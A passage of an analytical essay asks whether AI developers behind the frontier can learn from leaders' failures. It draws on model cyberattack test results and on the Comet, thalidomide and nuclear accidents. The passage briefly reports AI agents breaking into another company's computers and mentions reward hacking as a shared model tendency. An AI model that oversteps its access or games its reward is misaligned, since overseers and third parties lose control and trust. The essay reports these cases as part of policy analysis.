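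Nobody outside the companies knows how common this distillation is. According to Business Standard, Anthropic alleges that accounts linked to Alibaba drew 28.8 million exchanges from Claude in six weeks, and Alibaba denies it. The research firm IDC argues that a capable open model is not in itself evidence of improper distillation. Distillation could also make developers more likely to meet the same dangers, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up some of its faults.

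### Capability and exposure

The single-path assumption is that progress follows a single line of increasing capability. But danger also depends on exposure: how many people use a model, what tools it has, what safeguards surround it, and whether anyone can withdraw it. A follower can have greater exposure than the leader even if its model is less capable.

Suppose criminals try 10,000 times a month to use the models of each of our invented companies, Alder and Birch, for hacking. Alder's model runs behind a filter that stops 99 per cent of these attempts. A year ago its model succeeded in 10 per cent of the attempts that got through, and its present model succeeds in 30 per cent. Birch now has a model as capable as Alder's old one and releases the weights.

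| Model | Attempts that get through | Success rate | Successful attacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's old model, filtered | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Alder's present model, filtered | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Birch's open model, unfiltered | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

Birch could study Alder's records carefully, find that a model as capable as its own led to ten successful attacks a month, and decide that its model was safe to release. The release would then lead to a hundred times as many. Alder never ran an unfiltered model in public, so it has no experience of the conditions Birch would face. Similarly, Western reactor operators could not learn everything about their own plants from Chernobyl, which had a different design.

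The figures for Alder and Birch are invented, but UK AISI and CAISI found the same combination of lower capability and weaker protection in Kimi K3. In the 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with seven of ten for the strongest American model with its safeguards off. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot was about to release the weights.

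At those success rates, Kimi K3 would be used in more successful attacks than the American model if equal numbers of people tried to misuse each and the American company's filter stopped more than six attempts in seven. Real attacks would succeed less often, because the simulated network had no defenders. Criminals may also prefer a stronger model if they can get round its filter. Still, some criminals already find weaker open models useful. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

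The dangers a developer meets also depend on what ordinary people let its models do. In her September column, Thorbecke writes that a brief craze in China for an agent called OpenClaw showed that even people without technical training would experiment with such systems. American tests of unreleased models in sandboxes cannot show what happens when many inexperienced users give an agent access to their files and accounts.

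### Where China may be first

The country with the best models isn't necessarily the first to meet every danger, because a country with weaker models can be more exposed if it uses them more widely. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for tighter American export controls, divides the competition into four parts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic changes that follow. Anthropic, which itself competes to build the most capable models, considers that part the most important, but it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

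In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer thinks China might be the first country to face the social effects of AI on a mass scale. In August 2025, the Communist Party announced a plan for rapid AI adoption in six critical sectors of the economy. Singer worries most about the plan succeeding, because graduates could then lose job prospects faster than the state can respond. Technology companies have already had to turn off AI functions across the country for the four days of the 2025 university entrance exam to prevent cheating. He suggests that Western governments treat China as a live experiment and learn from both the disruption and the policies that follow it.

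For these dangers, the United States could be the one to learn from watching China. In October 2026, China's State Council told provincial authorities to require assessments of the risk to jobs before approving AI projects likely to cause major employment shocks, as Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Other governments could see whether these assessments save jobs before trying the policy themselves.

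China may not be far enough ahead to be useful in this way. Colville thinks AI's reach in Chinese daily life is probably still fairly limited. One estimate puts adoption in catering at 15 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by 2028. Qian warns that people often mistake Chinese plans for achievements, and the 2025 plan is easy to misread this way. The case may be stronger for physical uses. Graylin and colleagues say that service robots are already in commercial use and that China is further ahead in deploying technology in the physical world than many American visitors expect.

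American officials would also have trouble tracking AI's effects in China. Colville calls Chinese data notoriously unreliable. Chinese social media users threatened to boycott the chilli sauce maker Lao Gan Ma over a claim, attributed to one of its executives, that an AI inspection system had cut its quality control staff from 600 to 48. The company denied it. Anyone trying to learn from the United States how many jobs AI had replaced in China would have to settle many disputes like this one.

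A country can therefore face one kind of danger before other countries do and another kind after them, in the same year. This makes the advice to "accept second place" much vaguer than it first appears. A government that slowed work on its most advanced models but rushed existing ones into every factory and school would be choosing to face a different set of risks first.

### If the follower overtakes

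A follower that takes the lead no longer has anyone ahead of it to learn from. Anthropic's paper describes a possible 2028 in which the United States fails to tighten its controls and Chinese companies catch up or overtake it. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. Qian sees little sign that China is about to take the lead in general ability. She notes that Chinese models have tested months behind for the past year and that computing power remains a severe constraint.

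A developer who is behind is more likely to overtake the leader in a single ability than in all of them. Anthropic's own tests in September found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. One good release could put Z.AI ahead on that measure. Irregular's tests showed a much larger gap between GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

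A developer might not notice that it had taken the lead. American companies keep some of their strongest models private, so a Chinese company can't be sure whether an ability is new or merely unannounced. If it wrongly assumed that the Americans already had the ability, it would take their silence about any trouble as reassurance, when they had nothing to report because they had not developed the ability yet.

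A follower that took the lead would also start with a follower's staff and habits. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following regulations rather than a research priority. A company can manage this way while others discover the problems, but once in the lead it would need its own researchers to find new ones, and they take time to hire and train.

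If China took the lead, American developers might be able to observe the leader more closely than Chinese developers have, because they could test its open-weight models themselves. But this advantage may end too soon to matter. According to Ding and Anderson, China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed rules that could restrict overseas use of models it considers "world-leading", so outsiders could lose access to Chinese models just as those models take the lead.

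## When have latecomers gained from a pioneer's disasters?

Economists have long argued that latecomers can have an advantage. In the early 1950s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron pointed out that countries that industrialised after Britain, such as Germany and Russia, could borrow machines and methods that others had spent decades developing. He thought that the further behind a country started, the faster it could then grow.

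Business researchers say something similar about companies. According to a summary by Askell and colleagues, a pioneer may win patents, customers who are reluctant to switch, and first pick of scarce staff and equipment. A latecomer knows more about what regulators will demand and can adapt more easily when the market changes. Some of the researchers they cite think the advantages of coming late often outweigh those of coming first.

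This work is about costs and markets. It bears on safety indirectly, because companies have less reason to cut corners if being first is worth little. Historical cases are better evidence that latecomers can avoid a pioneer's accidents, and two of the best are the jet airliner and the drug thalidomide.

### The Comet

Britain was itself behind when it began work on the de Havilland Comet. American companies had large propeller airliners ready to sell when the Second World War ended. A British government committee knew that the noise and vibration of such aircraft tired passengers, according to Smithsonian, and Britain tried to get ahead by moving straight to jets. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service.

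The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. To keep passengers comfortable at that height, the cabin had to hold a pressure difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. Each flight stretched the cabin slightly and then let it relax. Enough repetitions can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load far smaller than the one needed to break it at once.

De Havilland believed that a cabin able to survive twice its working pressure would never fail from fatigue. The Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, agreed, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Official thinking began to change in 1952, and the next year de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a front section of the cabin. It lasted 18,000 cycles before it cracked at the corner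 of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so it took the result as proof that the cabin was safe.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC, the British state airline, stopped its Comet flights. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board considered every cause they could think of and judged fire the most likely. They also considered fatigue in the wings, but de Havilland's engineers believed the cabin was sound because of the 18,000 cycles. After many modifications, a safety board told the minister that nobody had found the cause but that "everything humanly possible has been done". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard, and the government withdrew the aircraft's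 certificate.

A rival that drew its lessons in March 1954 would therefore have drawn the wrong ones. It would have fitted steel plate around its engines, as the committee had recommended, and left its windows unchanged. An earlier crash, which killed 43 people near Calcutta in May 1953, had not helped either, because an Indian court blamed a violent storm. That is still the official explanation, although *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a study by the American aviation regulator (FAA), treats the crash as the first in a series of three.

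Arnold Hall, who ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a complete cabin. His staff took a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights and lowered it into a specially built tank. They filled both the tank and the cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out to simulate flights. A cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so a burst does limited damage and engineers can see where the break began.

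After another 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split open from the corner of a window. The cabin's total of about 3,060 flights was less than a third of the life de Havilland had expected. The aircraft lost near Elba and Naples had made only 1,290 and 900 flights, but the investigators did not find this strange, because under high stress the weakest of a group of supposedly identical structures may last only a ninth as long as the strongest. An Italian fishing boat later brought up part of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, which had signs of fatigue beside a window that covered a radio aerial.

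The 1953 test had misled de Havilland because engineers had already pressurised the same section to twice the normal level. This permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, which lowered the stress there in later tests. No Comet in service had been strengthened this way. The court thought this at least partly explained why the section lasted so much longer than the aircraft in the tank.

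Lord Cohen, a judge, led the inquiry and held its hearings in public. His report of February 1955 included the measured stresses and photographs of the cracks, and explained how the 1953 test had gone wrong. The court found that de Havilland had followed the good engineering practice of the time, which probably made it easier for the company to be frank. De Havilland published its findings in its own magazine and discussed them with British and overseas organisations, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

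### What did Boeing and Douglas learn?

The usual account is that the Americans profited from the Comet's disasters. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* says that the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 "had learned from the lessons of the Comet" by including fail-safe features, and that they took most of the sales.

A fail-safe structure has spare load paths and barriers that stop a crack from spreading, so it can survive the failure of one part. The Comet followed a "safe-life" approach, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. Safe-life design depends on an accurate estimate, and the one for the Comet's cabin was badly wrong.

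Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the 1830s, and by 1951 several transport aircraft had suffered early wing failures. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, an American radio series, the former de Havilland engineer Nevil Shute published a bestselling novel about fatigue, *No Highway*, in 1948, while the Comet was still being designed. Boeing also had its own jet experience. Air & Space magazine reports that the company's president, William Allen, knew no competitor could match its record in designing and building jets, most of which were for the military.

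The dates also limit what Boeing could have learned. The cabin at Farnborough split on 24 June 1954, and according to the film archive Periscope Film, Boeing's prototype first flew three weeks later, on 15 July. Boeing must have settled the prototype's structure before anyone knew why Comets were breaking up. But the production 707, a different and wider aircraft, didn't fly until December 1957, so Boeing had time to use the British findings. Douglas was better placed, because it committed to the DC-8 in the summer of 1955, a few months after Cohen reported.

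Boeing tested its fuselage against the kind of failure that destroyed the Comets. Boeing's *Operation Guillotine* describes a film that the company showed to airlines. In the film, two metal blades pierce a conventional pressurised fuselage, which disintegrates. Five blades then pierce a 707 fuselage, and only wisps of air escape. Periscope Film, which sells the film, says Boeing ran the tests to prevent accidents like the Comet's, but a seller's catalogue is weak evidence of the engineers' intentions.

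The American solution also went beyond the British findings. The court had recommended lower stresses, more measurement and tests on complete cabins, all of which make a crack less likely to start. Boeing designed its tear-resistant fuselage to survive a crack that started anywhere. An engineer could have reached that idea without the Comet, but the Comet showed that a respected company could test a cabin thoroughly and still be wrong about how long it would last. That is a strong argument for a design that doesn't depend on predicting the cabin's life correctly.

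There is good evidence that two Comet crashes, which killed 56 people, taught the industry how fatigue weakens pressurised cabins. Regulators turned part of that lesson into a rule. From July 1956, British requirements called for repeated loading of a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Later manufacturers could learn this part of the lesson by reading the rule. I would not credit the Comet with all of the Boeing 707's safety, since the record doesn't show which parts Boeing would have designed differently without it.

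The lesson was also narrow. In 1958, fatigue caused crashes of Boeing's own B-47 bombers, an older design. In 1988, 34 years after the Naples crash, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of fuselage in flight because of fatigue and failed bonding in the skin.

### How much time the Americans had

The 707 made its first scheduled Atlantic crossing on 26 October 1958, three weeks after a redesigned Comet began the first transatlantic jet service. This was nearly six and a half years after the original Comet entered service. The Elba crash came 20 months into that period and the court's report 13 months later, which left almost four years to use the findings.

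A much shorter lag would have put the latecomer in danger too, because fatigue builds up with use. The Elba aircraft averaged roughly 64 flights a month. If a rival had started six months after BOAC, with aircraft that had the same flaw and flew as often, its oldest would have made about 900 flights by the time of the Elba crash. The Comet near Naples broke up after 900 flights.

Copying can also shorten the time a latecomer has to learn from the pioneer's mistakes. The French company that built the Caravelle jet licensed the Comet's nose and cockpit layout in 1953, before anyone knew that Comet cabins were at risk. The Caravelle didn't enter service until 1959, so the company had time to correct anything it had copied, but a faster company might have put the pioneer's mistake into service before the pioneer found it.

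The other conditions of the canary argument also held. American jets had pressurised metal cabins and flew at similar heights, so they faced the same danger despite their different designs. Manufacturers had the engineers to act on the findings and a commercial reason to do so, since airlines wanted to know that a new jet would not burst. The crashes, though terrible, could not damage Boeing's aircraft.

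### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide on 1 October 1957, under the name Contergan. People could buy it without a prescription as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Nobody had tested it on pregnant women. It became one of the best-selling medicines in West Germany, and doctors eventually prescribed it in 46 countries.

In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The law at the time required a company to show that a drug was safe, but the company could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days.

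The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and asked for more. Each time she found a new submission incomplete, the 60 days started again.

On 31 December 1960 the British Medical Journal printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a family doctor in Scotland. Some of his patients had developed numbness and tingling in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time, and he asked whether the drug was to blame. Kelsey read the letter in February and asked Merrell about it. She had studied the effects of quinine on rabbit embryos during the war and knew that a drug could affect a foetus differently from its mother. In May she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, but the company had none.

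Meanwhile, doctors in several countries were seeing babies with very short or missing arms and legs. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, connected the injuries to thalidomide, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug later that month. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, published a similar warning in December. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962.

More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with injuries, and thousands of pregnancies ended in miscarriage. The national figures are less certain:

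| Country | On sale | Children affected |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | October 1957 to November 1961 | about 5,000 to 7,000 |
| United Kingdom | April 1958 to December 1961 | about 2,000 |
| Japan | January 1958 to September 1962 | about 300 |
| Canada | April 1961 to March 1962 | more than 100 |
| United States | never approved | 17 |

These numbers aren't strictly comparable. The German and British figures are estimates of all affected births, including babies who died soon afterwards, while the Japanese figure counts people the authorities later recognised as victims. The American figure is the official count and probably too low. Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as an "investigational" drug, which the law allowed before approval, and many of the doctors kept poor records. Jennifer Vanderbes, who has written a history of thalidomide in America, argues that the drug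 injured many more children there than the government acknowledged.

Even after a large correction, the United States would probably still have fared far better than West Germany, though it had more than three times as many people. But the normal delay before American sales would not have been long enough to achieve this. If the FDA had let the 60 days run out, Americans could have bought thalidomide from November 1960, 37 months after the West German launch. Lenz's warning came about 49 months after the launch, a year too late. Kelsey lengthened the delay by refusing to approve the drug.

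Kelsey also acted on a warning about a different injury. Florence described nerve damage in adults, which was sometimes permanent but much less serious than the harm to unborn children. He did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and Kelsey could only suspect that it might. The well-reported nerve damage gave her a reason to keep asking questions until the birth defects came to light. If she had treated the nerve damage as a minor side effect to print on the label, she would have followed the evidence reasonably well and still approved the drug.

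Canada shows how easily that could have happened. Merrell began selling thalidomide there in April 1961, three months after Florence's letter appeared in a journal that any Canadian doctor could read. Canada had nearly the same lag as the United States, the same evidence and the same company, but no official stopped the sale. The drug stayed on the Canadian market for three months after Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany, and on the Japanese market for about ten. The danger was public by then, so a lack of warning doesn't explain those delays.

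In other respects, the thalidomide case strongly favored a latecomer. The drug was the same chemical everywhere, so an injury in Hamburg was direct evidence about a pill in Chicago. The only children it harmed were those whose mothers took it. Still, national borders gave only partial protection, because some of the American mothers of affected children had obtained the drug abroad.

The American near miss also changed the law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten drug regulation, mainly out of concern about prices, but his bill had stalled. After newspapers reported in July 1962 what Kelsey had done, Congress quickly took the bill up again and passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, obtain consent from people in trials, and report harmful effects. They also needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas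 previously a drug was approved if the agency did not respond.

Requiring proof that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The provisions on trials and approval were more relevant to the weaknesses that Merrell had exposed. The United States acted soon after a disaster that had mostly happened elsewhere, whereas West Germany, which had suffered the most, didn't introduce a comparable approval system until 1976.

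### How far AI resembles these cases

The latecomers had years to learn from the pioneer, but most estimates of the lag between American and Chinese AI in 2026 are between four and seven months. Faster investigations make up for some of the difference. The Comet inquiry reported 13 months after the Elba crash, and the latecomers' lag was about six times as long. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack took 46 days, so a lag of 120 to 210 days is between 2.6 and 4.6 times as long. However, this comparison makes AI's position look better than it is, because it counts only the time after the accident. The Comet carried passengers for 20 months before the Elba crash, and thalidomide was on sale for four years before anyone publicly identified what it did to unborn children. If an AI danger took even a year to become apparent, a follower six months behind would already face it before the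 leader had noticed it.

In both cases, someone outside the company also had the legal power to keep the product off the market. The British minister could withdraw the Comet's certificate, and Kelsey could refuse Merrell's application. Nobody has that power over an AI model whose weights are already on computers around the world, and the American review of closed models before release is voluntary.

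The physical evidence was unusually good too. Farnborough could test another Comet built to the same drawings, and every thalidomide tablet contained the same molecule. Investigators can rerun an AI model many times, an advantage no crash investigator has. But outsiders usually can't run the leader's private models, and a follower's own model will have had different training. A shared tendency such as reward hacking is more like metal fatigue in general than a crack at a particular window. A developer who knows the tendency exists knows what to look for, but still has to find where its own system is weak.

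De Havilland also had little reason to hide its findings from foreign engineers once the court had published them, and the Americans had little reason to suspect it of exaggerating the danger to slow them down. Chinese officials do suspect American AI companies of exaggerating danger for that purpose. An AI failure can also harm other companies directly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, while a Comet breaking up over the Mediterranean could not bring down a rival's aircraft.

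The latecomers who did best had strong safety work of their own. Boeing tested a full-scale fuselage by driving blades through it, and Kelsey knew enough pharmacology to see that numb fingers, reported in a letter, could point to a risk to the foetus. Watching the pioneer did not replace that work, since Canada had the pioneer's warnings and still sold thalidomide.

These cases are also well known partly because the latecomers benefited, so they can't show how often latecomers benefit. Operators of nuclear power stations could read detailed reports on accidents abroad, but some later had serious accidents themselves.

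## Why did nuclear operators see accidents abroad and still have their own?

Nuclear operators had far more time to learn from one another than AI developers have. The accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine came seven years after the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the one at Fukushima in Japan came 25 years after that, so a lack of time can't explain the later accidents.

### Three Mile Island

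At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs water to cool it. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also concluded from their instruments that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The concrete containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

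President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. According to its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the plant's owners and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had in several important cases failed to gather enough information about safety problems, to analyse what they had, or to act on it.

The best example was Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and they found the fault after about 20 minutes, so the fuel wasn't damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to give its customers clearer instructions. It still hadn't done so 13 months later, when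 the valve stuck at Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island's operator later sought $4 billion from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, for not telling it about Davis-Besse, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*. The NRC rejected the complaint.

American operators learned much more from the accident than they had from the near miss. The Kemeny Commission put much of the blame on the control room operators' training and little on the operators themselves. A year later, Loring Mills, a spokesman for the industry's new safety institute, admitted in Time's *Energy: Lessons Learned in a Year* that the industry had been training people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly". Utilities bought simulators so that operators could practise for emergencies. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and required extra equipment for monitoring and controlling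 accidents, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Three Mile Island and Chernobyl*. In *Three Mile Island*, an NRC staff historian considers the accident the most important event in the first 50 years of American nuclear regulation.

### How Soviet officials read it

Soviet engineers had plenty to read about the accident at Three Mile Island. In February 1980, the Christian Science Monitor article *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* contrasted the "agonizing detail" available about it with the secrecy of other countries' nuclear programmes. Even in Britain, the energy minister had first learned of leaks at the Windscale plant from news reports.

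The evidence that Soviet officials thought such an accident could never happen to them is mostly indirect. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Great Tension’ Among Soviets Reported* (1986) reports that Lev Feoktistov, a senior nuclear official, said Soviet experts had been convinced such a tragedy "could never happen" in their country. But he said this three weeks after Chernobyl, and he was not describing how anyone had reacted in 1979. Yuri Svintsev, who ran a nuclear safety laboratory at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, had shown the same confidence earlier. In Time's *Energy: Soviets Go Atomaya Energiya*, he said Soviet reactors had no containment buildings because "the plants are so safe".

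Soviet designers had this confidence before Three Mile Island. American officials who toured Soviet plants in 1970 found that designers left out complicated backups for any accident they had judged virtually impossible, including a small accident growing into a large meltdown. The economist Robert Campbell quotes their report in *Soviet Energy Technologies* and adds that the country had no public forum where people could challenge such judgements.

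Soviet publications also cited past operation as evidence of safety. One reported that by January 1981 the country's plants had run for 137 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and that radioactivity near them had always stayed within the permitted limits. A record of that length is weak evidence about rare accidents, because a reactor type that had a disaster once in every 1,000 reactor-years on average would have an 87 per cent chance of getting through 137 without one. The record also left out a 1975 accident at Leningrad that released radioactive material.

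Three Mile Island may have strengthened the Soviets' case for building containment structures, but their policy began before the accident. Campbell cites an American report from 1974 showing that they already planned one for a new reactor at Novovoronezh, and Finland had insisted on one for the Soviet reactor it bought. Some Americans thought the Soviets had learned this lesson from Three Mile Island, including an expert named Goodman, who said in the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest* that the accident was why they began to build the structures.

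The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, later judged that the Soviet Union had not acted on the American lessons. The director general's foreword to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) lists these lessons as the systematic study of operating experience, better training and technical support, and control rooms that people can understand. The Soviets had more or less conceded the point about training in August 1986, when they told a meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl operators had had little chance to practise on a simulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*. Almost every American plant had a simulator by then.

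### Why Chernobyl was a different danger

The Soviets could not have learned about the faults of the RBMK, the reactor type at Chernobyl, from any report on Three Mile Island. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and the split atoms release more neutrons. The reaction depends on slowing these neutrons down. In most Western reactors, the cooling water does this, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. The RBMK used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mainly absorbed them, so when more of the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and produce more heat and more steam.

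This effect depended on the fuel. Losing all the water would have weakened the reaction with a fresh load, but with the mixture of new and old fuel in normal use, it would have strengthened the reaction by four to five times the amount needed for power to surge within a fraction of a second.

The control rods had a separate fault. Operators stop a reactor by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but most RBMK rods also had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could at first strengthen the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

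On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had planned to test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell and they couldn't restore it to that level, so they went ahead at 200. They had also withdrawn nearly all the control rods. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. The IAEA's advisers think the rods probably made the decisive difference, but accept that nobody may ever know for certain.

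The single-path assumption therefore held for the reactor's operators but not for its physics. Chernobyl's operators might have stopped the test when the power fell too low if they had been trained to expect emergencies, as American operators were after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### The Soviet Union's own warnings

An accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant in November 1975 damaged the first RBMK reactor. A ministry commission saw that the reactor's design was to blame, and in 1976 it recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system. But the official explanation was a badly made fuel channel. According to Soviet investigators whose 1991 report the IAEA published, nobody told those in charge of operating other RBMKs the real causes.

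Those operators did receive a new rule requiring them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core or shut the reactor down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at his plant understood the rule as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core. He had reason to defend himself, since a Soviet court sent him to prison for his part in the accident, but the IAEA's advisers also found that the operators misunderstood the rule. The operators did not know that too few rods in the core could make the reactor unstable and the shutdown system dangerous.

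In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods could raise the reactor's power. They found the same effect at another new reactor, Chernobyl's fourth. The plant's own account, Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, confirms this. The chief designer told all the RBMK plants about the effect and said he would restrict how many rods they could fully withdraw, but he never did, and people apparently forgot about the problem. Many believed the dangerous combination of conditions would never arise, but the staff at Chernobyl produced it in almost every detail two and a half years later.

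The authorities announced the main technical remedies less than a month and a half after the disaster. They could move so quickly because engineers had proposed most of those remedies years before.

At the Vienna meeting, however, Soviet officials blamed the accident on an unlikely series of violations by the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and repeated much of it. Western analysts then suggested that the rods had played a part, and Soviet experts admitted the effect in the autumn of 1987. The historian Sonja Schmid told the East European Film Bulletin that people inside the Soviet Union had discussed design flaws and bad management from the start, partly in private. As with the Comet, anyone who acted on the first official explanation would have missed a main cause.

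### How Japan read Chernobyl

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reported on Chernobyl in May 1987, months before the Soviets admitted the fault in the control rods. It found no urgent need to change Japanese regulations. Much of its reasoning was sound, because Japanese power reactors used water to slow the neutrons and had containment structures. They could not have exploded in the same way.

But Chernobyl also showed that an accident worse than the designers had planned for could happen, whatever its cause. Japanese regulators left preparation for such accidents largely to the utilities, asking them in 1992 to take voluntary measures. The official design guide of 1990 said that plants need not be designed for a long loss of electrical power, because someone could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators.

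On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded generators and switchgear in the plant's basements. Three of its six reactors suffered severe core damage, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. The plant released less than 15 per cent as much radioactive material into the air as Chernobyl did, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

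The IAEA's final report on the Fukushima accident blamed a "nuclear safety myth", the belief that an accident of this size was unthinkable, according to The Japan Times (2015). The report also found that several organisations shared responsibility for regulation and that it was unclear which could order a plant to act without delay. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's harsher inquiry, wrote in 2012 that a closed elite had lost interest in anything "not invented here", and that this was why the industry had not absorbed the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

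Some foreign lessons applied much more directly to Fukushima's weakness. In 1999 a storm flooded the French plant at Blayais and disabled some of its safety equipment. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site, including its usual power and cooling. Japan's regulator heard about the American measures but, according to the parliamentary inquiry, did not pass them on to the utilities.

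### China's pause

China had 13 reactors running in March 2011 and more than 25 under construction. On 16 March, five days after the tsunami, its State Council suspended approvals for new plants and ordered inspections of all plants that were running or under construction.

Chinese inspectors spent about nine months checking the country's nuclear plants after Fukushima, although officials could have dismissed the accident as irrelevant to China. Fukushima's reactors were old and boiled water inside the core, while nearly all of China's were newer and of another type. The inspectors judged the operating plants generally safe but found some with inadequate flood defences or no proper procedures for a severe accident. Operators then raised sea walls and bought mobile pumps and generators.

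The State Council resumed approvals on 24 October 2012. Newly approved reactors had to meet the latest international safety standards, and no inland plant could go ahead before 2016. The government aimed for 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, down from the 70 or more that officials had talked of before Fukushima.

Much of China's nuclear program stayed the same. China kept building nearly all the reactors it had started. The first two reactors to begin construction after the pause, at Yangjiang and Fuqing, used an older design that the government had approved before Fukushima. The safety regulator remained part of the environment ministry. Even the reduced target was well above the 40 gigawatts in the official 2007 plan, so China slowed its expansion without giving it up.

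Pausing was also fairly easy for China, because it got only about 2 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2011, whereas Japan had been getting nearly 30 per cent, and the pause didn't shut down any running reactors. China has not had a serious accident since, but this doesn't show that the pause prevented one, because most countries with nuclear power have never had a serious accident.

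### Bodies for sharing experience

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They report equipment failures and unexpected events to INPO, which analyses them and sends the lessons to every other member. This step was missing after Davis-Besse. INPO also sends teams, partly drawn from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It gives the results to the company's chief executive but not to the public.

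INPO cannot close a plant, so it relies on pressure from other companies, all of which would suffer if one of them had an accident. It also has some financial influence, because the industry's insurer considers its grades. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. INPO's president then wrote to the directors of the company that ran the plant that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left.

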